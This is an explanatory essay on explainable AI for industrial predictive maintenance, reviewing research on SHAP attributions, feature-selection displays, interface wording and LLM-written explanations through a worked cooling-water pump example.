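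Attributions sometimes agree with causes. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) compared SHAP's results with a causal diagram for a simulated chemical plant, and both highlighted the cooling and separation systems. This is encouraging for a well-instrumented process. But a diagram of recorded variables cannot show a cause that nobody recorded, and one built from the pump records could, like the attributions, connect current directly to failure.

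### Would a simpler model be better?

A plant can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short scorecard. For the pump, it might start at 5%, add six points for high vibration and subtract three for a cool bearing. The technician could cross out the temperature line and get 11%, the same as a rerun would give, without a separate explanation method. But the scorecard is less accurate. It gives this pump 8% instead of 6% because it can't account for a cool bearing mattering more when vibration is high. It can also still rely on proxies, as the very simple model in the grit example did.

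In Cummins and colleagues' survey, papers on forecasting remaining life more often explained a complex model afterwards, while papers on diagnosing faults more often used a readable one. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, offer a way to compare the two approaches in monetary terms. Their framework assumes that the readable model is less accurate but that its explanations make each job cheaper, for instance by showing the crew where to look.

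Their first test is whether acting on alarms saves money at all. It does if the cost of a service divided by the cost of a failure is less than the model's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. For the pump, that ratio is the familiar 8%, so at least 8% of the alarms must be real. Their second measure compares a model's savings with those of a perfect forecaster that gives no explanations:

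score = [recall − α × r × (recall + false alarms per failure)] / (1 − r)

Recall is the share of failures that the model catches, r is the ratio of service cost to failure cost, and α is the cost of a job with an explanation as a fraction of its cost without one. If explanations cut the cost of a job by 30%, α is 0.7.

In published results for an engine fault that Hughes and colleagues use as an example, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 and a readable linear model had 0.647. To make up for the linear model's false alarms, its explanations would have to cut maintenance costs by 35.3%. In a second example, with simulated data on 300 components, the readable model's explanations would have to cut maintenance costs by 37% if servicing a component cost half as much as a failure. If servicing cost less than 22% as much as a failure, even free maintenance would not make up for the readable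 model's errors.

The pump's ratio of 8% is well below the 22% limit, although that limit applies only to the two models in that simulation. Under the formula, a complex model for the pump that catches 95 of every 100 failures and raises 20 false alarms would score 0.933. A readable model that catches 85 would score at most 0.924, even if its explanations reduced the cost of every job to zero. Failures cost so much more than services that catching them matters far more than making the work cheaper.

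Hughes and colleagues assume a value for the saving from explanations rather than measuring it. Their framework also leaves out the benefit that matters most for local conditions, that an explanation might help a technician correct a forecast. At the pump's prices, cheaper work can save at most $4,000 per job, while servicing a pump that would otherwise have failed saves $46,000, more than eleven times as much. A plant can also keep the more accurate model and add SHAP or a rerun button, instead of choosing between a readable model and an unexplained one. Which option saves more depends on how many forecasts technicians correct with each and how many they make worse, which only tests with people can show.

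## Which factors should be shown, and how many?

A plant that keeps its complex model and adds an explanation still has to choose what to show on the screen. The cooling-water pump has only four inputs, so a display could list them all. Cassandro and Groth's hydrogen station recorded 95 variables, which is too many for a technician to read before deciding about one pump.

Some long lists of factors come from only a few measurements. Kozielski (2023), in *Contextual Explanations for Decision Support in Predictive Maintenance*, studied a coal crusher with a sensor on each side of its shaft. Each sensor recorded temperature and two measures of vibration. Analysts often add statistics such as the variance or the slope over a shift, and fifteen of these per measurement turned the six inputs into 90. An operator learns little from being told that the standard error of a slope set off an alarm,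 so Kozielski summed the attributions for each of the six measured quantities. When the sums weren't clear, he fitted a simpler stand-in model to the six original inputs and explained that instead.

Kozielski also doubts that a ranking of inputs is enough to expose a false alarm, and suggests showing the factors behind the preceding alarms too. Successive alarms caused by a developing fault should have similar factors, while those caused by unrelated oddities in the data may have very different ones. This history could also help technicians notice local conditions. If bearing temperature began to lower the pump's forecast on the day of a storm, the technician would have reason to check the gutter.

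### Two readers of the same display

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) treats the choice of factors as a problem of limited attention. In its model, an algorithm has all the readings for a case and reveals at most k of them. It gives no forecast or recommendation, so the reader must form an estimate from the readings shown. The algorithm can reveal only real readings, so it cannot invent a fact as a written summary might, but it can mislead by omission. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same outcome, and that the reader knows how common each combination of readings is.

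A naive reader takes the revealed readings at face value and fills the gaps with whatever is usual for such cases. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also draws conclusions from what it left out:

naive estimate = probability of the rest, given the readings shown

sophisticated estimate = probability of the rest, given the readings shown and the fact that the rule chose them

Suppose a pump display has room for one reading. It shows vibration if vibration is high, and otherwise it shows motor current. Today it says "motor current: high". The company has records for 200 pumps with high current:

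| Vibration | Pumps | Failures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Normal | 140 | 7 | 5% |
| All | 200 | 19 | 9.5% |

The naive reader doesn't know the vibration level, estimates the risk at 9.5%, and orders a service because that is above the 8% threshold. The sophisticated reader realises that high vibration would have taken the only slot, so vibration must be normal, the risk is 5%, and the pump doesn't need a service yet. The naive reader has spent $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,500.

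A technician who has learned that the display leaves out vibration when it is normal may also assume that the water is clean when the display doesn't mention it, even if the model has no data on local water quality. Technicians can safely make this inference only for quantities on the model's input list, so a plant that teaches them how its display selects factors should also give them the list.

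### Designing for the wrong reader

A display can be perfect for one reader and terrible for another. In an example adapted from Guo and Spiess, one reading is either 0 or 1, a more important one is either 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally common. The display can show only one reading. It shows the less important one when the sum of the two is odd and the more important one when it is even.

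A sophisticated reader can work out both readings from this. If the display shows the small reading as 1, the sum is odd, so the large reading must be 0. A naive reader doesn't make this inference and has to guess the large reading half the time. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the display always showed the large reading. Replacing the 9 with a larger odd number widens this gap, which has no upper limit.

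Designing for naive readers can also be a mistake, since a sophisticated reader might have learned more from a code. But it is the safer mistake, because in this model a sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one with any given display.

A display designed for naive readers is also much easier to compute. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even when readings are yes-or-no and the display shows only one. No known method can guarantee the best answer to such a problem in a practical time as it grows. For naive readers, software can take each case separately, try every permitted set of readings and keep the best. With 43 inputs, there are 13,287 sets of one, two or three. For longer displays, a greedy method adds the most useful reading, updates the reader's estimate and repeats. Guo and Spiess therefore advise designing for naive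 readers.

The best choice also depends on whether the display can change from case to case. Suppose a low-oil light is on for one pump in a hundred, while a valve is open on half of them. A fixed display with one slot should show the valve, because a reader who assumes the light is off will nearly always be right. A display that can change should show the light whenever it comes on. Guo and Spiess prove that showing the biggest surprises is best for a naive reader who wants to reconstruct all the readings, if the readings are yes-or-no and unrelated to one another.

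When readings are related, an accurate reading can mislead if it is shown alone. Suppose three situations are equally common: neither of two valves sticks, only valve A sticks, or only valve B sticks. Today neither sticks. A reader with no information gives each valve a one-in-three chance of sticking. If the display reports only that valve A is fine, a naive reader raises the estimate for valve B to one half, even though valve B is also fine. Reporting on both valves prevents this error.

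### Ten characteristics out of 43

Guo and Spiess tested several selection rules in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated naive reader saw some of each home's 43 characteristics and estimated the others, along with its market value. Errors in the estimated value made up half of the loss. A reader who saw nothing would have a loss of 1, and lower losses are better.

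| Selection rule | 1 shown | 3 shown | 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same characteristics for every home | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Each home's most unusual values | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Greedy choice for each home | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

With ten characteristics, the greedy choice had less than half the loss of the fixed set. It also did better than showing all 43, which gave a loss of 0.24. When Guo and Spiess had the greedy method stop once another characteristic would raise the loss, it showed 25 for the typical home and the loss was 0.13.

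These results are weaker support for short displays that change from case to case than they seem, because the greedy method had an advantage that no maintenance model can have. It compared each possible choice with the home's recorded value, which was what the reader was trying to estimate. If a home was worth more than its characteristics suggested, the method could show the large plot and omit the poor neighbourhood. This is how ten characteristics could beat all 43, which together explain only about half of the variation in value.

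To do the same for pumps, the software would have to know which ones were going to fail. It could instead aim to help the reader reproduce the model's forecast, but no shorter list could do better than showing every reading, from which an ideal reader could reproduce the forecast exactly. The rule that picks unusual characteristics doesn't use the home's value, and it did worse than the fixed set at every length. It also ignores how characteristics relate to one another, so a better rule might still beat a fixed set without using the home's value. The simulation also provides no evidence of information overload, because the simulated reader never tires.

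Guo and Spiess also simulated sophisticated readers. On the real homes, with three greedily chosen characteristics, these readers scored 0.26, slightly worse than the naive readers' 0.25. Guo and Spiess attribute this to a mismatch between the real homes and the statistical approximation the readers relied on. Technicians, too, could draw the wrong conclusion from an omission if their understanding of the fleet is slightly wrong.

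Guo and Spiess's main model assumes that readers have no private information. In an extension, they prove that private information cannot increase a sophisticated reader's average error with any given display. Designing for a sophisticated reader without private information therefore protects against the worst case. The proof does not cover naive readers, whom Guo and Spiess advise designing for. It also measures error only in how the reader reconstructs the prediction model's inputs. The technician at the wet pump could know every input exactly and still have to judge how the drip affects the risk.

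### What does the technician not already know?

A factor that predicts failure well may be useless to a technician who has already noticed it. Ziyang Guo (not the Guo of Guo and Spiess) and Jessica Hullman have worked on measuring what a piece of information adds to the decisions people already make. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define this as

added value = best average result from people's decisions and the new information − best average result from people's decisions alone

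Here "best" means the result someone would get by knowing all the relevant statistics and using them perfectly. Suppose technicians without a model would service 100 of 1,000 pumps and leave the other 900 running, and 45 of those 900 would fail. A vibration alert that picks out the same 100 pumps adds nothing, however accurate it is. An alert based on electrical current picks out 100 of the other 900, of which 25 would fail. Servicing these 100 pumps costs $400,000 and prevents $1,250,000 in failure costs, so this alert adds $850,000.

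Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. An explanation can help only because real people don't extract everything from the data in front of them.

They then measured how much explanations added in existing data. In a medical example with chest X-rays, LIME, SHAP and comparisons with similar patients each added little on their own to human decisions, which the researchers had inferred from radiologists' reports. Explanations also added little when people judged whether product reviews were positive, changing their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They added more when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, supplying between 26% and 39% of the value available beyond human judgment. Accuracy on that task rose by ten percentage points when LIME highlighted the words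 that mattered to the model, but it also rose by seven points when the software highlighted random words, so much of the gain may have had little to do with what the explanation contained.

An explanation that contains little information can still be useful. Guo and colleagues point out that it may steer people towards their private information, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable. The temperature row could steer a technician who has seen the gutter towards that observation.

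*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, a version of SHAP that changes which factors stand out by dividing up the prediction's added value instead of the prediction itself. Calculating that added value requires a record of what people decide without the model.

In one experiment, 421 people each priced 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Everyone saw six characteristics of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that only the model could use them. One group also saw a SHAP table, and another saw the table with highlights on the rows where the model could contribute the most.

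| What people saw with the estimate | Fall in average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.0 |
| SHAP table | 5.9 |
| SHAP table with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.9 |

The ordinary factor display was no better than no display, and the highlights improved on it by about one point. The experiment favoured the method, because the researchers had built in facts that the model could use and people couldn't, and the highlights marked those facts. With a local condition the gap is reversed, and the wet pump's technician needs to see where the model may be missing something. Guo and colleagues leave cases with private information to future work.

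A plant would also struggle to collect the data. It would need to know what technicians decided before they saw the forecast and which pumps then failed. Once a technician services a pump, nobody finds out whether it would have failed without the service.

With enough such records, though, a plant could test whether its technicians have any private information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes checking whether people's decisions improve a prediction that already uses all the model's inputs. Suppose several pumps have the same readings and the same 6% forecast risk of failure. If the pumps that technicians would service fail 12% of the time and the rest fail 4% of the time, the technicians have information that isn't in the model's inputs.

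### Searching the written record

The plant's own text contains some facts that the model lacks, such as a remark that a bearing had no grease. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to pick out such facts. Their method lists the findings that occur in past texts and estimates how much each would improve decisions made from the recommendation alone. It then rewards the language model for picking out findings that help, and gives no reward for findings that aren't in the text.

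In a test with 232 people, a few relevant facts helped more than a second opinion. Participants predicted whether reviewers as a whole had judged a chatbot conversation toxic, and the recommendation was the verdict of one demographic group. They were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% when they also saw ComplLLM's findings, which were chosen with the recommendation in mind. Accuracy was 48.0% with findings chosen without regard to the recommendation and 48.2% with a direct prediction from a strong model.

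A plant could search its remarks fields in the same way, but the method suits recurring problems better than local ones. It discards findings too rare for their effect to be estimated reliably, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may matter to experts. When two doctors reviewed its output on heart patients, a cardiologist noticed that it had missed a relevant history of heart problems. A gutter that leaks onto one pump is probably too rare for the method to keep, and the search can't find it if nobody has written it down.

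### The largest factor may not be the one to check

Most factor displays rank inputs by the size of their attributions. With room for one row, the pump's display would show vibration (+5) and drop bearing temperature (−4), so the technician would see nothing to connect with the leaking gutter. Rerunning the model without each reading gives a different order of importance:

| Reading the technician distrusts | Forecast without it | Decision |
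|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 2% | Wait, as before |
| Bearing temperature | 11% | Service instead of waiting |

Doubts about the vibration sensor can't change this decision, because removing its reading only moves the forecast further below 8%. The display should therefore prioritize the inputs that lower the estimated risk when the model recommends waiting, and those that raise it when the model recommends a service. It should still include the vibration row, so that technicians can see the forecast already includes vibration and don't count it twice.

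How often technicians can know something about an input also matters. Suppose that in 3% of the pumps with this display, a technician can see that the bearing is cool for some reason other than good health. At a risk of 11%, servicing saves an average of $1,500, so the temperature row is worth about $45 each time it appears. A sensor sealed inside the motor might have a larger attribution, but showing it will not help technicians correct the forecast if they can never tell that it is wrong.

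Even an input with an attribution of zero may need correcting. Suppose the log shows that a pump was overhauled 900 hours ago, which is ordinary for the fleet and leaves the forecast unchanged. The technician remembers that the crew ran out of time and never did the work, so the true figure is 9,000 hours. The attribution describes only the effect of the logged value, not the effect the true value would have. A ranking by attribution size would never bring this input to the technician's attention, but a list of inputs with their current values would.

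Four values are easy to check. With 95 variables, the plant could group related ones and have the software vary each group over a plausible range to find which could reverse the recommendation. The display could then start with those that a technician can check on site. None of the experiments above tested this ordering with people who had private information.

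## How should the explanation be worded and drawn for maintenance staff?

Even the right factors are useless to a technician who can't read them. Here is an accurate display for the wet pump:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| P07_VIB_RMS_z | 2.10 | +1.00 |
| P07_BRG_T_z | −1.90 | −0.80 |

*Status: healthy. Confidence: high.*

The two features are vibration and bearing temperature, under the developers' own labels. The values show how many standard deviations each reading is from the fleet's average. The contributions are SHAP attributions on the log-odds scale, which many models use internally, so the numbers look very different from +5 and −4 percentage points. A technician who has just walked under the leaking gutter would have to work out that "BRG_T_z" refers to bearing temperature before connecting it with the water.

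### Names that a technician would use

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes similar trouble in five projects, none of them in maintenance. In one, child-welfare screeners used a risk score and a factor display to decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the inputs, not from the model or the type of explanation. People had chosen these inputs by hand and named them in ordinary English, yet one was "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

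"Interpretable" is therefore too vague a goal, and Zytek and colleagues divide it into separate properties. These are the most relevant ones, with examples for the pump:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Free of unfamiliar codes | "Bearing temperature", not "BRG_T" |
| Human-worded | Phrased as the users would phrase it | "Cooler than usual", not "temperature normal: FALSE" |
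| Understandable | A real-world quantity that users can reason about | 41 °C, not −1.90 |
| Meaningful | Users can see why it would matter | Bearing temperature, not the pump's asset number |
| Trackable | Linked to the data behind it | A daily average with that day's readings |
| Simulatable | Users could recalculate it | "Average of the last 24 hours", not "recent temperature" |

Software often has to rescale readings before a model can use them, and Zytek and colleagues recommend converting them back for the reader. They also suggest combining related inputs into broader concepts. This shortens the display but can hide information the technician needs. If the pump's display merged vibration and temperature into "bearing condition: +1 point", the technician would no longer see the four-point deduction for the cool bearing.

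Some engineered statistics have no everyday equivalent. Kurtosis measures how much of a signal's variation comes from rare, sharp spikes, and it can reveal a chipped bearing before the overall vibration rises. Replacing it in the model with bearing temperature would make the display clearer but could lose that early warning. The plant could instead keep kurtosis and label it "sharp knocks in the vibration signal", with a link to the signal. However, a technician might think from this label that someone had heard the knocking.

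A project on wind-turbine brake pads shows how hard it is to write good labels. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes work with an energy company on displays for a model that predicts early brake-pad failure from about 1,400 inputs. Sending technicians up a turbine is expensive and can be dangerous, so the company wants to investigate only when it has good reason. The prototype sorts the factors into plain categories such as "brake" and "wind", but one row reads 'The maximum of the "WROT_Brk2HyTmp5_sd"', with a value of 0.3188. The paper presents these labels as meaningful to the end users. They may be meaningful to analysts who work with the codes every day, but a technician on site might not know which part of the brake to look at.

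### Staff who stand between developers and technicians

The people who act on a forecast rarely have time to test displays, and those without machine learning experience may struggle to say what would help. Zytek and colleagues therefore worked on the turbine displays with staff they call "bridges", who understand both the models and the work. At the energy company, the bridges are the monitoring and analysis team, who spot problems with the model's help and send summaries to the operations and maintenance team. A summary might say that a brake pad will probably fail because its caliper is getting hotter. The operations team decides what to do and passes serious cases to the wind farm.

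Bridges can try out a display and suggest specific changes, which saves the technicians' time, but bridges may not know the local conditions at each turbine. Some site teams may review the forecast and its factors, while others just carry out the operations team's suggestions. A technician who receives only the instruction "inspect the brake" has no reason to mention that someone replaced the caliper's temperature sensor last week. The work order should include the factors behind the forecast as well as the job.

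The turbine project had not yet tested whether its displays improved decisions. Zytek and colleagues planned to use them for one to three months and compare the results with earlier periods. Brake pads fail only about once a month across all the turbines, too rarely for a count of failures to show much in that time. They thought a more promising measure was the share of alerts that the operations team investigated further. That share is practical to track, but a persuasive explanation could increase it even when the alerts are wrong.

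### A chart, a sentence or both?

Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and usability evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS prototype*, asked nine maintenance experts from five Canadian mines to plan a week's work on a fictitious fleet of underground vehicles. The experts then ranked four ways of presenting a forecast of a vehicle's remaining life:

1. the number of engine-hours left
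2. the same number with a confidence score
3. a description in plain English, with a suggested action
4. a chart of the likely remaining life and a maintenance timeline, as well as the suggestion

Six of the nine participants ranked the chart first, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the plain description. Some preferred the chart even though they did not fully understand it at first glance. Two others found it hard to understand and therefore useless, and the participants who weren't supervisors preferred the description. Because the chart version kept the suggested action, its popularity supports showing a chart with words rather than dropping the words.

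The group consisted of five supervisors, a planner, an assistant specialist and two data managers, so the result may not apply to the mechanics who repair the vehicles. Preferences also varied in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where laypeople rated six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. The style they preferred depended on the person and the situation. For the technician at the pump, a short sentence beside a chart seems a safer choice than a chart alone.

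The VulcanH test provides little evidence about catching errors. None of the four presentations included the factors behind the forecast. During the planning task, seven of the nine experts followed the software's suggestions without questioning them. This did no harm, because Robatto Simard and colleagues had scripted the suggestions to be reliable. The researchers also did not score the finished schedules, so nobody knows which presentation would have led to the best plan or exposed a bad suggestion.

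### Percentages or plain words?

In *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022) at Idaho National Laboratory designed a display that gave a model's confidence in words, because people often misjudge probabilities. The model classified a nuclear plant's cooling-water pumps as healthy or as having a fouled waterbox, a chamber that the cooling water flows through. The display described the model's confidence as low (50–70%), medium (71–90%) or high (above 90%), and users could see the exact percentage by holding the cursor over the word.

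These labels would be misleading for the wet pump. A 6% risk of failure means 94% confidence that the pump is healthy, so the screen would read "healthy, high confidence". If the technician reran the model without the bearing temperature, the risk would rise to 11% and the label would change to "healthy, medium confidence". That sounds like a reason to wait, even though servicing is worthwhile above 8%. Words are easier to take in, but the technician needs the number and the threshold to know whether a correction matters.

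Each factor needs a number so that technicians can judge whether removing its effect could change the decision. "Low temperature reduces the risk" is hard to misread, but it doesn't show the size of the reduction. A rounded figure such as "about 4 points" is precise enough. Decimal places would suggest more precision than attributions have, since attributions vary with the comparison baseline and with retraining.

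Two participants each worked through six cases with the Idaho display. They chose to delay maintenance in 11 of the 12 decisions, including three of the four where the model reported fouling with medium or high confidence. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell which decisions were right, so the test shows only what made the participants hesitate.

One reason was that the model used motor temperatures, which the participants considered useless for diagnosing fouling. They trusted the model less when these temperatures ranked highly, and they recommended removing two of them from the main display. The model would still have used both, so the display would have been more convincing but the forecast would have been the same. Removing rows this way would also hide the most important one from the wet pump's technician. It would be better to test whether the inputs belong in the model. One of the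 two temperatures followed the seasons in the plant's data, so the model might have treated a time of year as a sign of a fault.

### What to show beside a reading

Both participants also wanted to see how readings had changed over time, and the expected motor current alongside the actual one. This information would help technicians spot local conditions. A bearing temperature of 41 °C is hard to judge alone, but a fall from 55 °C in one day, with no change in load, suggests that something outside the bearing is cooling it, because a worn bearing doesn't recover overnight.

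Idaho's next version, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), included much of this. The app shows each signal's recent history with a forecast for the next 24 hours, and can add failure thresholds. Users can plot several signals together. Another chart shows where the current reading falls among the values in the training data. Some context is less helpful, such as a LIME factor that gives the motor current as between 46.52 and 258.61 amps, a range so wide that it rules out very little.

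A normal range can also hide a local condition. If the software recalculates the range from recent weeks, a gutter that drips all autumn will eventually make 41 °C look normal. The plant should set the range from a period when staff had checked the pump and found it in good order.

The display should show the age of each reading, which is easy to add and can reveal that a sensor stopped sending data yesterday. It should also mark any value that the software has filled in. In the satellite project that Zytek and colleagues describe, people who monitored the signals were confused when a chart didn't distinguish real data from estimates. These details take up space, so on a small screen they could appear when the technician taps a reading.

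### Telling staff what the model does not know

The Idaho app also has a place for warnings about data unlike the model's training data. Walker and colleagues tested the need for such warnings with models that predict a motor's temperature. They trained the models on periods when the cooling water warmed by 15 °F or less, then tested them on 972 readings from periods when it warmed by more. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals from one common method, the random forest, contained it for 43% of the test readings closest to the training data and only 4% of those furthest away. A high confidence score can therefore be badly wrong when a machine is running in conditions missing from the training data.

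The drip would probably not set off this kind of warning, because plenty of pumps in the records have cool bearings, though for other reasons. A standing statement covers this gap by listing what the model has no data on, such as leaks, water quality and unlogged repairs. But staff may stop noticing a sentence that never changes, and nobody can list everything a model lacks. A short list of conditions that have caused trouble at this plant is more useful than a page of disclaimers, as long as someone updates it when the model's inputs change.

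A prompt such as "Is anything about this machine unusual today?" goes further by asking for the technician's knowledge. It is broad enough that a technician could mention the sand in the strainer, which is unrelated to any displayed factor. But technicians may respond with trivial reports or an automatic "no". A question about one reading is easier to answer and gives the plant something specific to check, but it won't lead the technician to mention the sand. The pump's display has room for both questions.

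### The pump display, redrawn

*Recommendation: wait. Risk of failure in the next 30 days: 6%. Servicing is worthwhile above 8%.*

| Reading | Now | Normal at this load | Updated | Effect on risk | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature | 41 °C (55 °C until Tuesday) | 50–60 °C | 2 minutes ago | Lowers it by about 4 points | 11%: service |
| Vibration | 6.2 mm/s (steady for 3 weeks) | 2–5 mm/s | 2 minutes ago | Raises it by about 5 points | 2%: wait |
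| Motor current | 40 A (steady) | 38–43 A | 2 minutes ago | Almost none | 6%: wait |
| Hours since overhaul | 1,100 | Not applicable | From a work order closed 46 days ago | Almost none | 6%: wait |

*The model uses only these four readings. It has no information about leaks, water quality, noise, temporary repairs or unlogged work.*

*Could anything other than the bearing's condition be keeping it cool? Is anything else about this machine unusual today?*

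The table lists temperature first because doubts about it could reverse the recommendation, as the last column shows. It gives the source of the overhaul figure so that someone who remembers an unfinished job can challenge it. The table also serves as the input list because this model has only four inputs, but a model with 1,400 would need a separate list.

Much of this layout follows what users asked for, which doesn't prove that it would improve their decisions. Walker and colleagues surveyed 32 people at a conference about a reduced version of the Idaho app. Twenty-seven agreed that it gave enough information for them to trust the model's recommendation, and 28 agreed that the chart of factors made them more comfortable with it. Only seven said they would trust the model if it contradicted their own conclusion. The respondents were probably not the intended users, and they made no maintenance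 decisions.

Walker and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which staff would make 12 maintenance decisions, some with the model's recommendation and some without. They planned to record accuracy and speed, but the main measure was how confident people felt. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, because an explanation can make people more confident without improving their decisions.

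### Explanations written by language models

A large language model can turn a table of factors into a paragraph. The software gives it the forecast, the readings, the attributions and some background, and prompts it for an explanation that a non-specialist can follow. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists several such systems, including HuntGPT, which lets operators ask follow-up questions about a predicted security threat. These explanations can be easier to read than the attributions. In a test of the clinical system *NEURON* (2026), written explanations scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human understanding, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output. The written explanations also covered inputs accounting for 94% of the total attribution.

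Errors occur when the language model writes what sounds plausible instead of what the table shows. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked whether several language models reported each factor's value, direction and rank correctly. All of them got at least 90% of the values right on every dataset, but the two small models got the direction right only 71–76% of the time. The small models were also more prone than the others to mistakes that sound plausible. In data on German loans, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, although it sounds like a risk.

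The same could happen with a pump. Suppose pumps in the plant's records fail most often just after an overhaul, because of faulty reassembly. A long time since the last overhaul would then lower the forecast risk of failure. A language model might still write that the "overdue overhaul" raises the risk, because people usually say that about overhauls, and few technicians would notice the mistake.

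Software can catch some of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the finished text. The system then compares them with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back for correction. This would catch the wrong direction for the overhaul, but it could miss an invented cause. The sentence "the bearing is running cool because it is well lubricated, which lowers the risk" would pass because the direction matches the table, even though the lubrication is invented. At the wet pump, that sentence would give the technician a false reason to stop wondering about the temperature.

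Even a faithful explanation may not help. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had language models explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then used other language-model runs as simulated readers. When asked how large a forecast's error was, these readers were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation. The difference was too small to be meaningful.

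In a second experiment, explanations raised the readers' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale. Explanations written for a different week raised it to 3.90, although this increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither kind detectably changed accuracy.

In the experiment most relevant to local conditions, Lukassen and colleagues altered past consumption figures so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high, then asked simulated readers whether each forecast was reliable. The readers spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a written explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations had described the altered figures as if they made sense. An explanation of the wet pump could similarly present its cool bearing as a good sign.

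These results come from simulated readers and one household, so people might react differently. The models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might detect the odd figures. Lukassen and colleagues suggest calculating warnings about unusual data separately and showing them before the text, so that fluent prose can't obscure them.

For the pump, the plant could use a fill-in-the-blank template instead of a language model: "The bearing is at 41 °C, cooler than normal, which lowers the estimated risk by about 4 points." A template can't answer questions, and it becomes monotonous. But its numbers and the direction of the effect come straight from the table, and it leaves the technician to work out why the temperature is low.

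## Does knowing the model's inputs help people use what only they know?

The redrawn pump display shows that the model uses only four readings. Knowing this should help a technician tell which observations could justify changing the forecast. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested a simple version of this idea in online experiments. Their participants forecast product demand instead of pump failures, but like the technician under the gutter, they had a relevant fact that the algorithm didn't receive.

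### Meeting the algorithm halfway

Participants made forecasts for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecast for each one. They had two facts about every product, a public feature that the algorithm also used and a private feature that it did not. Demand followed this formula:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature + noise

Suppose the private feature averages 40 across all products and is unrelated to the public one. An algorithm that lacks the private feature forecasts best by assuming the average, which adds 0.75 × 40 = 30 to every forecast. For a product with a public feature of 50, it forecasts 131 + 80 + 30 = 241. If this product's private feature is 80, the best forecast is 131 + 80 + 60 = 271. A participant can reach this by adding 30 to 241 for the above-average private feature, without working out the public feature's effect.

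Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to do something else, which they call naive advice weighting. People make their own forecast from everything they know and then settle somewhere between it and the algorithm's:

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

The weight w stays the same from product to product, whether or not the private information matters. To see the harm in this, compare the product above with one whose private feature is exactly average. Suppose the participant's own forecasts are 20 too low both times, and w is one half:

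| | Private feature of 80 | Private feature of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 271 | 241 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 241 | 241 |
| Participant's own forecast | 251 | 221 |
| Halfway between the two | 246 (25 too low) | 231 (10 too low) |
| Algorithm's forecast, adjusted only for the private feature | 271 | 241 |

The halfway forecast is too close to the algorithm's for the product on the left and too far from it for the product on the right, where the algorithm's forecast needed no correction. A different weight can't fix both forecasts, because relying more on the algorithm improves the one on the right but worsens the one on the left.

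The experiment confirmed that people lean towards this habit, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it raised forecasting error by between 20% and 61%.

The habit would be just as unhelpful with the three pumps that share a 6% forecast. Suppose the technician would put each at 12% without the model. Averaging the two figures gives 9% for each pump, so the technician services all three, including the one whose rough bearing the vibration sensor has already picked up. Giving the model 80% of the weight produces 7.2% for each, so the technician leaves all three running, including the wet one and the gritty one. No fixed weight leads to the right decision on all three pumps, because their forecasts are the same and so are the technician's first guesses, so the technician has to consider what each guess is based on.

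### What the list changed

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which variables the algorithm used. Forecasting error fell by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. Participants got better at judging when to depart from its forecast and by how much. Describing the data used to train the algorithm brought no significant improvement.

That difference makes sense if the habit is the problem. A description of the training data may help someone decide how far to trust an algorithm in general, that is, to choose a better w. A list of the algorithm's variables shows what it left out of each forecast, so people can adjust only for what is missing.

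The disclosure that helped was a list of the model's inputs, the same for every product. It didn't show how much each factor contributed, so the 25% is not evidence that attributions such as "+5 points for vibration" would have a similar effect. A list suits a plant with a small budget because it costs almost nothing. It also doesn't depend on the choice of explanation method or on how the model was last retrained.

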